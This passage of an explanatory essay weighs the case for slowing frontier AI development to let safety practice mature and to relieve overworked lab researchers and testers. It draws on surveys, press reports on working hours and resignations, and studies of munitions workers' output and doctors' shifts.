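# Slowing AI development to let the field mature and to spare its researchers

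## What does slowing AI mean, and what is the argument?

Slowing AI development means deliberately reducing the rate at which AI systems gain new abilities, without ending the work altogether. Proponents usually want this to apply only to frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of ability yet reached, and to the few companies that can afford to build them. They give two reasons, often together. The first is that safety work (making models controllable, secure and well tested) is younger than capability work (making models able to do more) and needs time to catch up. The second is that the people doing both kinds of work are becoming exhausted.

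"Slowing" can mean several things. A company can delay a model's public release while its own staff go on using it. It can also postpone a large training run. Training starts with pretraining, a long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its general abilities, and a frontier run takes so much computing hardware that very few organisations can start one. This is why Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI risk, singled out large runs in 2023. The rest of AI research seemed too scattered across labs, universities and the internet for anyone to slow it by decree.

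A company can also limit its use of AI to build better AI. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sent four researchers into the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks. In November 2026 they concluded that development there, judged by test scores, was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Field, Douglas and Krueger had already interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. A limit on the size of training runs might do little about this risk,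 because models could still help find better methods for runs under the limit.

Slowing AI can also mean publishing less. A lab can withhold results that would help its rivals, or a whole research community can decide to publish less often. The second has more to do with working habits than with dangerous knowledge.

Slowing also takes different forms. A pause temporarily stops a specified activity, while a slowdown continues it at a lower rate. "Pacing", a word that spread in 2026, means holding capability progress to a rate that safety work can match. Developers can also agree to continue until a particular danger sign appears, then stop. The Planned Obsolescence essay combined all of these. It argued for slowing down at once and slowing more later, with developers making models slightly bigger, stopping to test them, and repeating the cycle. The most important stop would come when the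 next model looked powerful enough to make humans obsolete.

A pause could end on a set date, as a six-month pause would, or when a condition is met. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post of November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, had called for a pause until alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and security are in a much better state. Somebody would have to judge when that condition had been met.

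A pause can also leave an overhang, a buildup of unused computing power or ideas that could make progress jump when the pause ends. In comments that a reader collected under the Planned Obsolescence essay, Matthew Barnett thought a sudden jump more dangerous than steady progress. He granted that governments could lift a ban on large training runs gradually, but pointed out that a war might lead them to drop it all at once. This objection is strongest against a complete stop on large runs and much weaker against a slower pace.

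### The argument in six premises

The World Health Organization describes burnout as a syndrome that results from chronic, poorly managed stress at work, and classes it as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. It has three dimensions: exhaustion, growing mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness. These closely follow the work of the psychologist Christina Maslach, whose questionnaire measures emotional exhaustion, depersonalisation (treating the people one works with as objects) and a reduced sense of accomplishment. Long hours alone are therefore not burnout. Moral distress, the strain of taking part in work that one believes may do harm, is also different from burnout, because a well-rested person can feel it just as strongly.

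A mature field has tested methods, shared standards, independent checks and enough trained people to apply them. An outsider can look for each of these by asking, for example, whether two teams that test the same model reach the same verdict, whether the method that caught last year's faults also caught this year's, and whether examiners can get in without the company's permission. As of late 2026, examiners mostly need that permission. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, but the company still decides whether to grant such access, and Mother Jones judged the arrangement far short of the independence expected of bank examiners.

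With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Safety practice lags behind the capability of the models.
2. Time would let it catch up.
3. The present pace exhausts the people who build and test the models.
4. Exhausted people do worse safety work.
5. Slowing down would relieve both problems: developers would spend the extra time on safety, and their staff would get some rest.
6. Slowing down is feasible.

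The case for letting the field mature depends on premises 1, 2 and 6, and on the half of premise 5 that concerns safety. It does not depend on anyone being tired, because the methods could still be too crude for the models if every engineer at every lab were well rested.

The case for sparing the researchers needs premises 3 and 6 and the other half of premise 5. It doesn't depend on safety, since working people to exhaustion is bad for them whatever they are building. On its own, however, it is a weak reason to slow a whole technology, because an employer can first try cheaper remedies, such as hiring more people or capping hours. Premise 4 broadens the case. If tired people miss faults, exhaustion is one cause of the lag, and someone who cares only about safety has reason to care about working hours.

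Either argument can therefore fail while the other holds. They can also conflict. For example, a company might stop training models for two months and have its safety staff work every weekend, which would help the field mature but harm the researchers.

Premises 2 and 5 look alike, but someone could accept that time could help and still doubt that companies would use it well. Planned Obsolescence raised this doubt in 2023, arguing that a few months off would gain little by themselves but a great deal if people used them to set up binding standards and good tests for dangerous abilities. Both cases depend on premise 6, and competition is the main threat to it. Unilateral slowing, in which one company or country slows without a matching commitment from its rivals, may simply give a rival the lead.

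### The 2023 letter and the people who signed it

Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, argued in a 2022 essay for taking the idea of slowing AI seriously. The idea reached a wide public through *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, dated 22 March 2023. The institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

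OpenAI had written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used. The Future of Life Institute replied in the letter, "That point is now." Its request was narrower than much of the later argument suggests. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the institute was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of systems already on the market. In the letter, the institute also asked governments for measures including liability rules for harm caused by AI, public money for safety research and new regulators.

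OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented on the letter when Fortune (2023) covered it on 29 March. The letter's page shows 31,810 signatures, while several writers in 2023 put the number at 50,000 or more. The six-month pause did not happen. In mid-2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (NDTV, *Will AI End Humanity?*). The statement did not commit them to slowing down, and leading companies did not pause parts of their own work until 2026.

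In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of the earliest signatories why they had signed. The two MIT students emailed the first hundred whose addresses they could find, along with nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, 21 through conversations and the rest through forms. They wrote the paper for a course and it has not been peer reviewed, but the interviewees read and approved how it represents them.

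Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter he had signed. Most did not share its fears of an apocalypse. The signatories did agree that AI was moving too fast, and they hoped a public statement would alert regulators and the public, or give a cautious company a justification for slowing down. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia suspected that the letter had slowed the labs a little, but admitted that nobody could know.

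Their reasons resemble the argument for letting the field mature. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and reward), observed that a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge does not just build one and let the public try it. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, asked what would happen if railway companies moved fast and broke things. Phillip Isola of MIT explained with some sympathy why people do the opposite of what the civil engineer does. He said that consequences are hard to foresee and that many people think regulation comes only after a first catastrophe. Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand answered that with AI there might be only one chance to get something right.

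The exhaustion of researchers hardly comes up. Reiner liked the idea of giving everybody "a chance to breathe a bit", but when Struckman and Kupiec discuss working conditions, they mean those of badly paid content moderators and data labellers. Concern for the people inside the labs seems to have become part of the argument later.

The sample of 37 signatories shows that signing the letter was poor evidence of support for the pause itself, though a sample drawn only from people who signed cannot show what AI researchers think in general. In a summary for Communications of the ACM, Struckman and Kupiec added that the experts had no clear proposals for what should come next. Another signatory, a former Google employee, conceded in The Conversation that a six-month moratorium would not solve everything and asked instead for "a sustainable pace of progress".

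### How many AI researchers want slower progress?

The latest figures come from a small poll of 103 AI researchers by Cybernews, an online publication, between 1 and 9 October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted developers to slow work on the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. If it is the same poll, more than one researcher in ten wanted a stop. With 103 respondents, a result near half could be off by about ten points either way even in a random sample, and online polls rarely use random samples.

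In its October 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked a more careful question about what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. The *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the full breakdown of the 675 answers.

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
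| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

About 35% wanted slower progress and about 38% wanted it faster. Support for slowing was this low even though respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removed the fear of losing to a rival as a reason to oppose it. Opinion may have shifted by the time of the 2026 poll, but the two results don't show a trend, because Cybernews asked a different group about frontier systems in particular.

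Many researchers apparently accept that safety lags without concluding that progress should slow. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports broad agreement in the 2023 survey that research on reducing AI's risks deserves higher priority. Opinions also vary by job. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals. Most of the safety researchers, who numbered only about ten, wanted artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system as capable as a human across most intellectual work) "eventually, but not soon". There was little consensus within or between the other groups.

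The American public is less divided. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 63% of US adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

Researchers have become more worried about AI. AI Impacts ran its survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The 1,580 researchers in that analysis had all published at leading academic venues. Premise 3 is about the working lives of people at the frontier companies, but AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few people from those companies, which publish less and less at these venues.

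## How overworked are the people who build and test AI?

Some researchers at the leading AI companies work extremely long hours, and several people at the British government's AI testing institute have gone on sick leave with stress. Nobody knows how common this is, because almost all the evidence comes from journalists' interviews and from people who chose to write about their own jobs.

The accounts also describe different kinds of strain, which newspapers tend to lump together as "burnout". Some people work too many hours. Others, especially testers, face deadlines tied to someone else's product launch. Some suffer moral distress because they fear that the systems they work on will do serious harm. One person can experience all three at once, but a shorter week would not relieve them equally.

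### Working hours at the AI companies

Most talk of 100-hour weeks goes back to one newspaper report. In *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race*, Olson and Bobrowsky (2025) reported for the Wall Street Journal that top researchers and executives at Silicon Valley's biggest AI labs were regularly working 80 to 100 hours a week, or roughly 11 to 14 hours a day averaged over seven days.

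Other outlets soon exaggerated the claim. The trade publication PYMNTS headlined its summary *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, but Olson and Bobrowsky had written of a "relatively small subset of workers" in the fuller text of their report, which JL (2025) reposted in *AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks As Pressure For Results*. Many of these workers were improving the core models or building new abilities into products, and they often kept working after lower-paid colleagues had gone home. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) made the same point and added that some of these experts earned seven figures.

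In August 2026 the BBC published interviews with current and former workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and TechSpot summarised them. The workers reported similar hours, though these vary with the person and the time of year. For comparison, the table includes "996", a schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week that Chinese technology companies made famous.

| Who | Hours a week | Source |
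|---|---|---|
| Top researchers and executives at the biggest labs | 80–100, regularly | Olson and Bobrowsky |
| Some OpenAI and Anthropic employees, during major development pushes | More than 90, sometimes for weeks | TechSpot |
| One former OpenAI technical employee | At least 70, in most weeks | TechSpot |
| The same person at a later AI startup | About 50–60, except before releases | TechSpot |
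| Anyone on a 996 schedule | 72 | Axios |

All the figures from the labs are people's own estimates, and people can easily exaggerate a bad month when they recall it. Some independent evidence comes from Ramp, an expense-management company, which recorded a surge in Saturday takeaway orders from San Francisco restaurants on corporate cards, to levels far above those in earlier years and in other American cities. More people are probably spending Saturdays in San Francisco offices, but the orders don't show whether they work on AI or when they go home. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC, and Meta and Google declined to comment.

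People most often attribute the long hours to competition, but the nature of the work adds to them. Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, told the Wall Street Journal that the work is hard to schedule because nobody knows exactly what a training run will produce until it finishes, or what the model will do until people test it. Some companies appoint "captains", who watch a model's outputs closely for a short rotation or oversee a product's development for several weeks. Batson compared the intensity to working in an improvised testing lab during the Covid-19 pandemic.

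Nathan Lambert, who trains the open Olmo models, gives a more technical explanation in Interconnects' *Burning out*. He recalls that around the launch of ChatGPT, post-training (the later stages of training, which shape how a model behaves) had two or three separate steps that one or two people could manage. Now whole teams merge and reorder many saved versions of a model, and somebody has to keep track of it all. He thinks there are as many easy improvements to find as a year earlier, but each takes more effort. He also believes that the chance to work at the cutting edge is disappearing, which makes people reluctant to rest now and catch up later.

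AI tools don't seem to have shortened these people's working hours. OpenAI encouraged other employers in 2026 to experiment with a four-day week, but the former employee in the table said the company had not tried one while they were there, and described "crisis meetings" and weekend work. The tools may even add to their work. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied 200 employees of one American technology company from April to December 2025, as Willison (2026) notes in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*. People who used AI worked faster, took on more tasks and worked later in the day. A study of one company is weak evidence for a general rule, and the researchers did not identify the company as an AI lab.

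Startups are more open about what they expect. Nolan (2025), in *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China's outlawed 996 model*, quotes job adverts from Rilla, an AI startup in New York, which ask for people excited about working about 70 hours a week in person. Rilla's head of growth said nearly all of its 80 staff worked a 996 schedule. Orosz (2025), in *The Pulse #142*, wrote that weeks of 80 hours or more were becoming the norm across AI startups. The investment firm Khosla Ventures, an early backer of OpenAI, also advertised in October 2026 for a chief of staff who would work from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. for three years and be on call at nights and weekends, according to the Korean newspaper 서울신문's *하루 12시간, 과로할 직원 구해요* (2026).

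These adverts are better evidence than anonymous interviews, because an employer has put the hours in writing. But most come from businesses that don't train frontier models, so they reflect the culture around the big labs more than the labs themselves. Google does train frontier models, and in February 2025 its co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on Gemini that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity. That is a long week, but much shorter than those in the headlines.

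### Do they choose these hours?

Many of the people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said the long hours had worn them down and kept them from family and friends, but they also said repeatedly that they worked those hours by choice. Some had become multimillionaires, although several had not had time to spend the money. Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described colleagues who took no holidays and had no time for the people they loved, but she was also "very excited that nerds are having our moment". Batson called his research the most interesting scientific question in the world.

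Lambert takes this enthusiasm seriously. He rowed for Cornell University in a team that won three championships in four years, and says his work on language models similarly involves total commitment, tiny margins, and long stretches of dull effort before a team can compare itself with its rivals. He writes that the core staff at OpenAI often seem to "absolutely love it". He dismisses the comparison with war as out of touch and calls some of the online boasting about hours performative. But he says overwork affects him and his friends, and that his own writing and technical judgement suffer when he is burnt out. He thinks people reach their limit sooner if they are driven neither by a mission nor by the prospect of a fortune.

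So people can enjoy a job they chose and still be worn out by it. The choice is also more limited than it sounds. A doctoral student who had spent a Saturday catching up on work commented under Lambert's essay that nobody was forcing them, but that anyone who was not "all in" would miss the interesting projects. Some people at Meta had even less choice. A current and a former employee told the BBC that workers talked of being "drafted" onto AI teams, and the former employee said the only way to refuse was to quit. Meta has reportedly since softened the practice.

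High pay weakens some complaints about overwork, because a researcher with several million dollars can leave a job far more easily than most tired workers can. Such a researcher may also reasonably decide that three hard years are worth it. But interviews with people who stayed will mostly reach those who can bear the hours. In *I'm not doing 996*, Verna, a mother of two who works at a fast-growing AI company, writes that she loves her job but refuses to work that schedule. She keeps meeting talented people who are excited about AI but hesitate to join AI companies because they have children. Reports on how AI staff feel about their hours leave out anyone who stays away for that reason.

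### Testers and other people's deadlines

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It is among the largest and best-funded government bodies of its kind, with roughly 100 employees and £360 million of public money, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Its staff see some models before the public does, but each model's developer decides when it will be ready and when to announce it, so the testers have to fit their work around those dates.

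Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, for example, and AISI released its findings six days later. AISI may have had the model for some time before the announcement, so its staff may have had more than six days to do the work. But a report on a model's dangers is much less useful if it comes out long after the model does, and the institute cannot schedule a break when several companies release models close together.

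The Financial Times reported on 22 September 2026 that several AISI employees were on sick leave because of stress and were receiving counselling. According to the South Korean broadcaster SBS, the newspaper's sources described low morale and burnout, and blamed tight schedules for testing unreleased models and worry about how fast the technology was improving and spreading. Four people spoke about the testing deadlines, according to the Ukrainian news site Babel. A former employee instead blamed the belief that you are working on the most important problem in the world, which can produce a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture, according to Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*.

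This is the best evidence that pace is hurting safety staff in particular. Having several people on sick leave is serious for an institute of about 100, especially if few others share their skills. However, many workplaces of that size have somebody off with stress at any given time, and the Financial Times' sources gave neither an exact number nor a figure for earlier years. They also named several causes, so it is unclear from their accounts how much of the harm came from deadlines.

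Not everyone at AISI describes it this way. In *Reflections on AISI*, a research director who had moved there from DeepMind called it "my favourite job to date" and praised colleagues for taking AI seriously and trying to make the world better. The director was leaving for family reasons and planned to start a new safety research organisation. A senior manager's working life may differ a good deal from that of a tester facing a deadline, but the essay is some evidence against the idea that the whole institute is miserable.

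The testers' worry about the technology has some basis in their own results. By November 2026 AISI had written to the British prime minister that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Such findings may trouble the people doing the testing even if they work normal hours.

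### Data workers

Many people who help build AI work outside the labs. Contractors write difficult questions for models, grade the answers and correct mistakes, and AI companies use the results in training. Some of these jobs go to lawyers, bankers, programmers and journalists and can pay well but have their own pressures.

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* follows a communications specialist, under the pseudonym Victoria, who took work for a leading AI lab through an online broker. At first she enjoyed watching her earnings rise on the screen. Then the client sharply cut the time it allowed for each task, and contractors lost pay on tasks that ran over. At about the same time, the number of people on the project tripled, so they had to compete for tasks. She concluded that the client wanted enough workers waiting to start every task immediately.

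She struggled with the time limit on each task and the risk of having no work the next day. Counting weekly hours would capture neither. A contractor can be under severe pressure during a 25-hour week, while a salaried researcher may spend 70 hours on problems they chose themselves. Data workers also have much less power to slow down, because the broker can easily give their tasks to someone else.

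One anonymous worker's account can't represent a whole industry, but better evidence is scarce. This is partly because of confidentiality clauses like those in Victoria's contract, which led her to hide her name, and partly because the platforms hold the records of task times and unpaid work.

### What people said when they left

The resignations of 2026 attracted a lot of attention. The people who left gave quite different reasons, though commentators often treat the resignations as one wave of burnout.

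Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the AI startup Thinking Machines Lab who had worked at OpenAI, comes closest to describing overwork. In July 2026 she said she was stepping down because of prolonged stress and health problems. She told colleagues that she could no longer keep up the pace a startup demands, and that she had been ill more often in the past seven months than at any other time in her life. She did not name an illness. *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that took her account from Business Insider, also describes two executives at other AI companies who stepped back with diagnosed illnesses. It gives no evidence that work caused those illnesses, so their cases are not evidence of long hours.

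Hieu Pham left OpenAI and returned to Vietnam. He said that building something extremely intelligent takes a toll, and he described worsening mental health as real, miserable, frightening and dangerous. His remarks, as SBS reports them, don't separate the effects of long hours from those of fear about what the work might lead to.

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 to study poetry. He wrote to colleagues that the world was in danger and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to act according to one's values. This resembles moral distress much more than tiredness, and he did not complain about his hours in the passages the press has quoted.

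Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September. He said the companies' race towards self-improving AI was "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (LBC, *PM acknowledges AI 'risks' as Anthropic expert says tech 'could kill all humans'*). He then told the BBC that AI staff were "genuinely frightened" (The News International, *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says*, 2026). His argument is about danger and doesn't depend on how many hours AI staff work.

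Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for solving alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). But he believed the company was trying its best, and he was still working there, whereas Coxon, who had much the same fear, had decided not to stay.

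One Google DeepMind employee told the Financial Times that making AI safer felt like an impossible mission. The employee said many people were leaving or taking sick leave for their mental health, with some feeling that they were losing control and others that they were building something harmful. The employee was referring to a dispute in April over the use of Google's models in classified American military work, which shorter working hours alone would not resolve.

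The Financial Times also counted more than a dozen senior researchers who, over two years, left OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind after expressing concern about safety. This figure reflects disagreement over safety, so it doesn't measure burnout. It also leaves out anyone who quit from exhaustion without saying so publicly.

### How common is burnout?

No published study appears to have used a validated scale, such as Maslach's questionnaire, to measure burnout among researchers at the frontier AI companies or the people who test their models. Such a study would need to compare scores from a random sample of staff with those of other occupations. It would also need answers from people who had left. Employers hold the staff lists and have little reason to publish a bad result.

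Surveys of the wider technology industry are a poor substitute, because the results depend heavily on what counts as burnout. Ensono, a technology services company, surveyed 1,500 women in tech in 2026, and 87% said they were experiencing burnout, according to TechRadar's *Women in tech are reporting higher levels of burnout than ever before*. The share who called themselves at least moderately burnt out was much lower, though still over half. The company's poll relied on respondents' own assessments, not diagnoses, and covered only women. But if figures like these are roughly right, burnout is widespread in ordinary technology jobs, and a high rate at an AI lab would not by itself show that the race to build better models had caused it.

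Because the numbers are missing, overwork could be more or less common than news reports suggest. Journalists look for striking cases, and people in distress have more reason to contact them. But the most exhausted people may be too busy, loyal or worried about their careers to talk, and some have already left.

Premise 3, that the present pace exhausts the people who build and test the models, therefore holds for some of them. The evidence is strongest for small core teams pushing towards a release and for part of the staff at AISI. It is much weaker for AI researchers in general, and it does not yet support the claim that most of them are burnt out.

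## Does exhaustion make AI less safe?

Exhaustion probably makes AI less safe, but nobody has shown this directly. No published study appears to have compared the faults that tired and rested AI safety teams miss. Premise 4, that exhausted people do worse safety work, therefore rests on analogy with factories, hospitals and ordinary software companies.

Overwork could make AI less safe in several ways. A tired tester may overlook a strange result. A team that has fallen behind may skip some of its tests. Someone who burns out may resign and take knowledge that they never wrote down. A single remedy may not fix all of these problems. Shorter hours would help the tired tester, for example, but would leave a team with a fixed launch date even less time for its tests.

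### Hours and output

The best-known figures on long working hours come from British munitions factories in the First World War, where many men worked 70 to 90 hours a week to meet the army's need for shells. In 1915 the government set up a committee on the health of munitions workers, whose investigators collected records of hours and output. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) analysed these records with modern statistical methods.

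His main data are 122 weekly averages for four groups of workers in one large factory, where they did jobs such as shaping fuse parts and cutting screw threads. Their hours ranged from 24 to 72.5 a week. Up to 49 hours, output rose in proportion to hours. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. The workers made roughly as much in 56 hours as in 70.

Weeks that included Sunday work also produced about 10% less than weeks with the same total hours but no Sunday work. Pencavel estimated that someone working eight hours a day for six days would produce slightly more than someone working ten hours a day for seven. He later argued in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016) that a long week also leaves people too little time to recover, so their work suffers the following week.

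Pencavel was cautious about the peak because few weeks went beyond it. He thought it safer to conclude that output hardly changed as hours rose above 60. Nobody assigned the hours at random, and wartime workers may have pushed through fatigue that would have slowed them in peacetime. The records also leave out people who were off sick, which probably makes long hours look less harmful than they were.

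By contrast, soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?* reports that a modern study of call-centre staff, Collewet and Sauermann (2017), found no threshold. When the same person worked 1% longer in a day, they handled about 0.9% more calls. But the study compared longer and shorter days, so it is weak evidence about 80-hour weeks.

AI research differs from both jobs because its output is harder to count than shells or calls, and one good idea may be worth more than a month of routine work. The munitions figures also measure output rather than mistakes. Research on injuries is a little more relevant. Pencavel cites a study of more than ten thousand American workers in which those who worked at least 60 hours a week had a 23% higher injury rate than others, after the researchers adjusted for several other differences. Some injuries presumably result from lapses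 of attention, which are also the concern with a tired tester.

### Doctors' shifts and patient safety

Medicine has better evidence on mistakes, because researchers have randomly assigned doctors to different schedules and recorded what happened. In *Effect of Reducing Interns’ Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (2004), Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues studied interns (doctors in their first year of training) in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital.

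Each intern worked a traditional schedule in one unit and a shorter one in the other. The traditional schedule was 77 to 81 hours a week, with up to 34 hours in a row. The shorter one was at most 63 hours a week, with about 16 in a row, and four interns shared the work that three had done before. Doctors followed the interns day and night and noted suspected errors. Two other doctors then judged each suspected error without knowing which schedule the intern was on.

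| Per 1,000 days of patient care | Traditional schedule | Shorter schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors by interns | 136.0 | 100.1 |
| Serious diagnostic errors by interns | 18.6 | 3.3 |
| Preventable injuries caused by interns' errors | 20.9 | 16.5 |
| Preventable injuries in the units as a whole | 38.6 | 38.5 |

Interns made 36% more serious errors on the traditional schedule. The large gap in diagnostic errors is based on only 24 errors on the traditional schedule and three on the other. Neither difference in injuries was statistically significant, but the trial was much too small to settle whether injuries differed. It had only an 11% chance of detecting a 25% difference in the injuries that interns caused. The trial is good evidence that better-rested interns make fewer serious errors, but weak evidence on whether fewer patients come to harm.

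Two larger American trials later tested looser limits on doctors' shifts. One of them, iCOMPARE, covered 63 training programmes in internal medicine in 2015 and 2016, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Longer Work Shifts by Residents Don’t Raise Risk to Patients*. Half the programmes kept the standard rules, which limited first-year doctors to 16 hours at a stretch. The other half could schedule longer shifts, but both groups had to stay within 80 hours a week.

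In the flexible programmes, the share of patients who died within 30 days fell from 12.6% in the year before the trial to 12.5% during it, while in the standard programmes it fell from 12.7% to 12.2% (Becker's Hospital Review, *Longer resident shifts don’t threaten patient safety, study finds*). *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules* (Silber, Bellini and colleagues, 2019) concluded that flexibility had not worsened deaths or several other measures of safety. It could not rule out a meaningful increase in long hospital stays or in readmissions within 30 days. The FIRST trial, which tested flexible hours for trainee surgeons, also found that they did not increase deaths by more than the margin its researchers had set.

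Landrigan and Czeisler (2019), who had worked on the Boston trial, called iCOMPARE's margin unreasonable in a letter, *Patient Safety under Flexible and Standard Duty-Hour Rules*, because it was based on a rise in deaths from 12.5% to 13.5%. Many patients die of their illness however well their doctors perform. Even if errors caused a quarter of the deaths, fatal errors could rise by nearly a third before the total reached 13.5%.

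Still, the trials contradict each other less than they seem to. The Boston researchers cut the working week by nearly 20 hours and added a fourth intern. iCOMPARE kept the same weekly limit and changed only the rules on how hospitals could divide those hours into shifts. The trials also measured different outcomes. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* warns against equating errors that hurt nobody with actual harm, and the Boston trial found no clear difference in actual harm either.

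Handovers are another likely reason. When doctors work shorter shifts, they either look after more patients at once or pass patients to colleagues more often. The Boston interns had a standard form for handovers and an hour's overlap between shifts, yet the night intern often didn't know the history of patients whom the day intern had admitted. A hospital that cut shifts without these precautions could easily lose what it gained from rested staff. Supervision also protects patients. In Boston, about half of the interns' serious errors on the traditional schedule never reached the patient, and the researchers credited nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors with catching them.

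Limits on hours don't always reduce fatigue. *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education*, a review of the medical evidence, describes a group of American trainee paediatricians whose sleep and working hours hardly changed after new limits came in. It also describes a British study in which doctors on a 48-hour week made fewer errors than those on a 56-hour week. Overall, it concludes that the evidence doesn't establish that limits on hours make patients safer.

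Laboratory research shows most clearly that going without sleep impairs people, but an 80-hour week spread over seven days still leaves time to sleep every night. The findings on 30-hour shifts therefore apply more to an AI tester who works through the night before a launch than to one who works long but regular days. Evidence on nurses is closer to the second case. *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession* describes a study in which working overtime was associated with about twice the odds of making at least one error. However, the nurses were not assigned overtime at random, so busy wards may have caused both the overtime and the errors.

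AI testers can often leave a task until morning, whereas a patient in intensive care needs somebody all night. Shorter hours should therefore cause fewer handovers in AI than in a hospital. But an AI tester's mistakes may be less likely to be caught than a doctor's. A nurse can see that a patient is struggling to breathe, while a dangerous ability a tester missed may go unnoticed until somebody uses it.

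### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how hours, mistakes and deadlines interact. Suppose a tester completes one unit of work an hour for the first 50 hours of a week. Their rate then falls to 75% of normal for ten hours, 50% for the next ten and 25% for the last ten. An 80-hour week therefore yields 65 units, which is 30% more work than a 50-hour week for 60% more hours. If output instead followed Pencavel's munitions curve and stayed flat after the peak, the gain would be only about 12%.

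Now suppose a new model needs 65 units of testing and each unit contains four faults, 260 in all. The tester misses 10% of faults when working 50 hours a week and 15% when working 80.

| Schedule | Faults missed in testing | Faults in the untested part | Total that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 80-hour week | 39 | 0 | 39 |
| 50 hours a week, and the launch waits | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| One 50-hour week, and the launch goes ahead | 20 | 60 | 80 |

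The tired tester lets through 50% more faults than the rested one. But if the company shortens the week and keeps the same launch date, about twice as many faults get through as with the 80-hour week. So when the launch date is fixed, working people to exhaustion can be safer than shortening their hours.

In this example, rest improves safety only if the company gives the tester another 15 hours or finds someone else to do the remaining work. Hiring a second tester would not delay the launch. The burnout argument for slowing is therefore strongest where skilled testers are scarce, because hiring is then unrealistic.

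A second check on all the work would also help. If the two checkers miss faults independently, about three faults get past them when both are rested and about six when both are tired. A second checker is very useful even when tired, but fatigue does proportionally more damage when it affects every layer of checking.

The result depends on how much exhaustion raises the miss rate, which nobody appears to have measured for AI testing. If the rate didn't rise at all, testers working 80-hour weeks would miss the same 26 faults as testers on the slower schedule and finish sooner.

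### Rushed tests

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a systematic review of 102 papers, found that most of the high-quality studies reported higher productivity but lower-quality work under time pressure. The pressure usually came from mistakes in estimating how much work a project would take. Frontier AI projects are probably prone to the same mistakes because training runs are so unpredictable.

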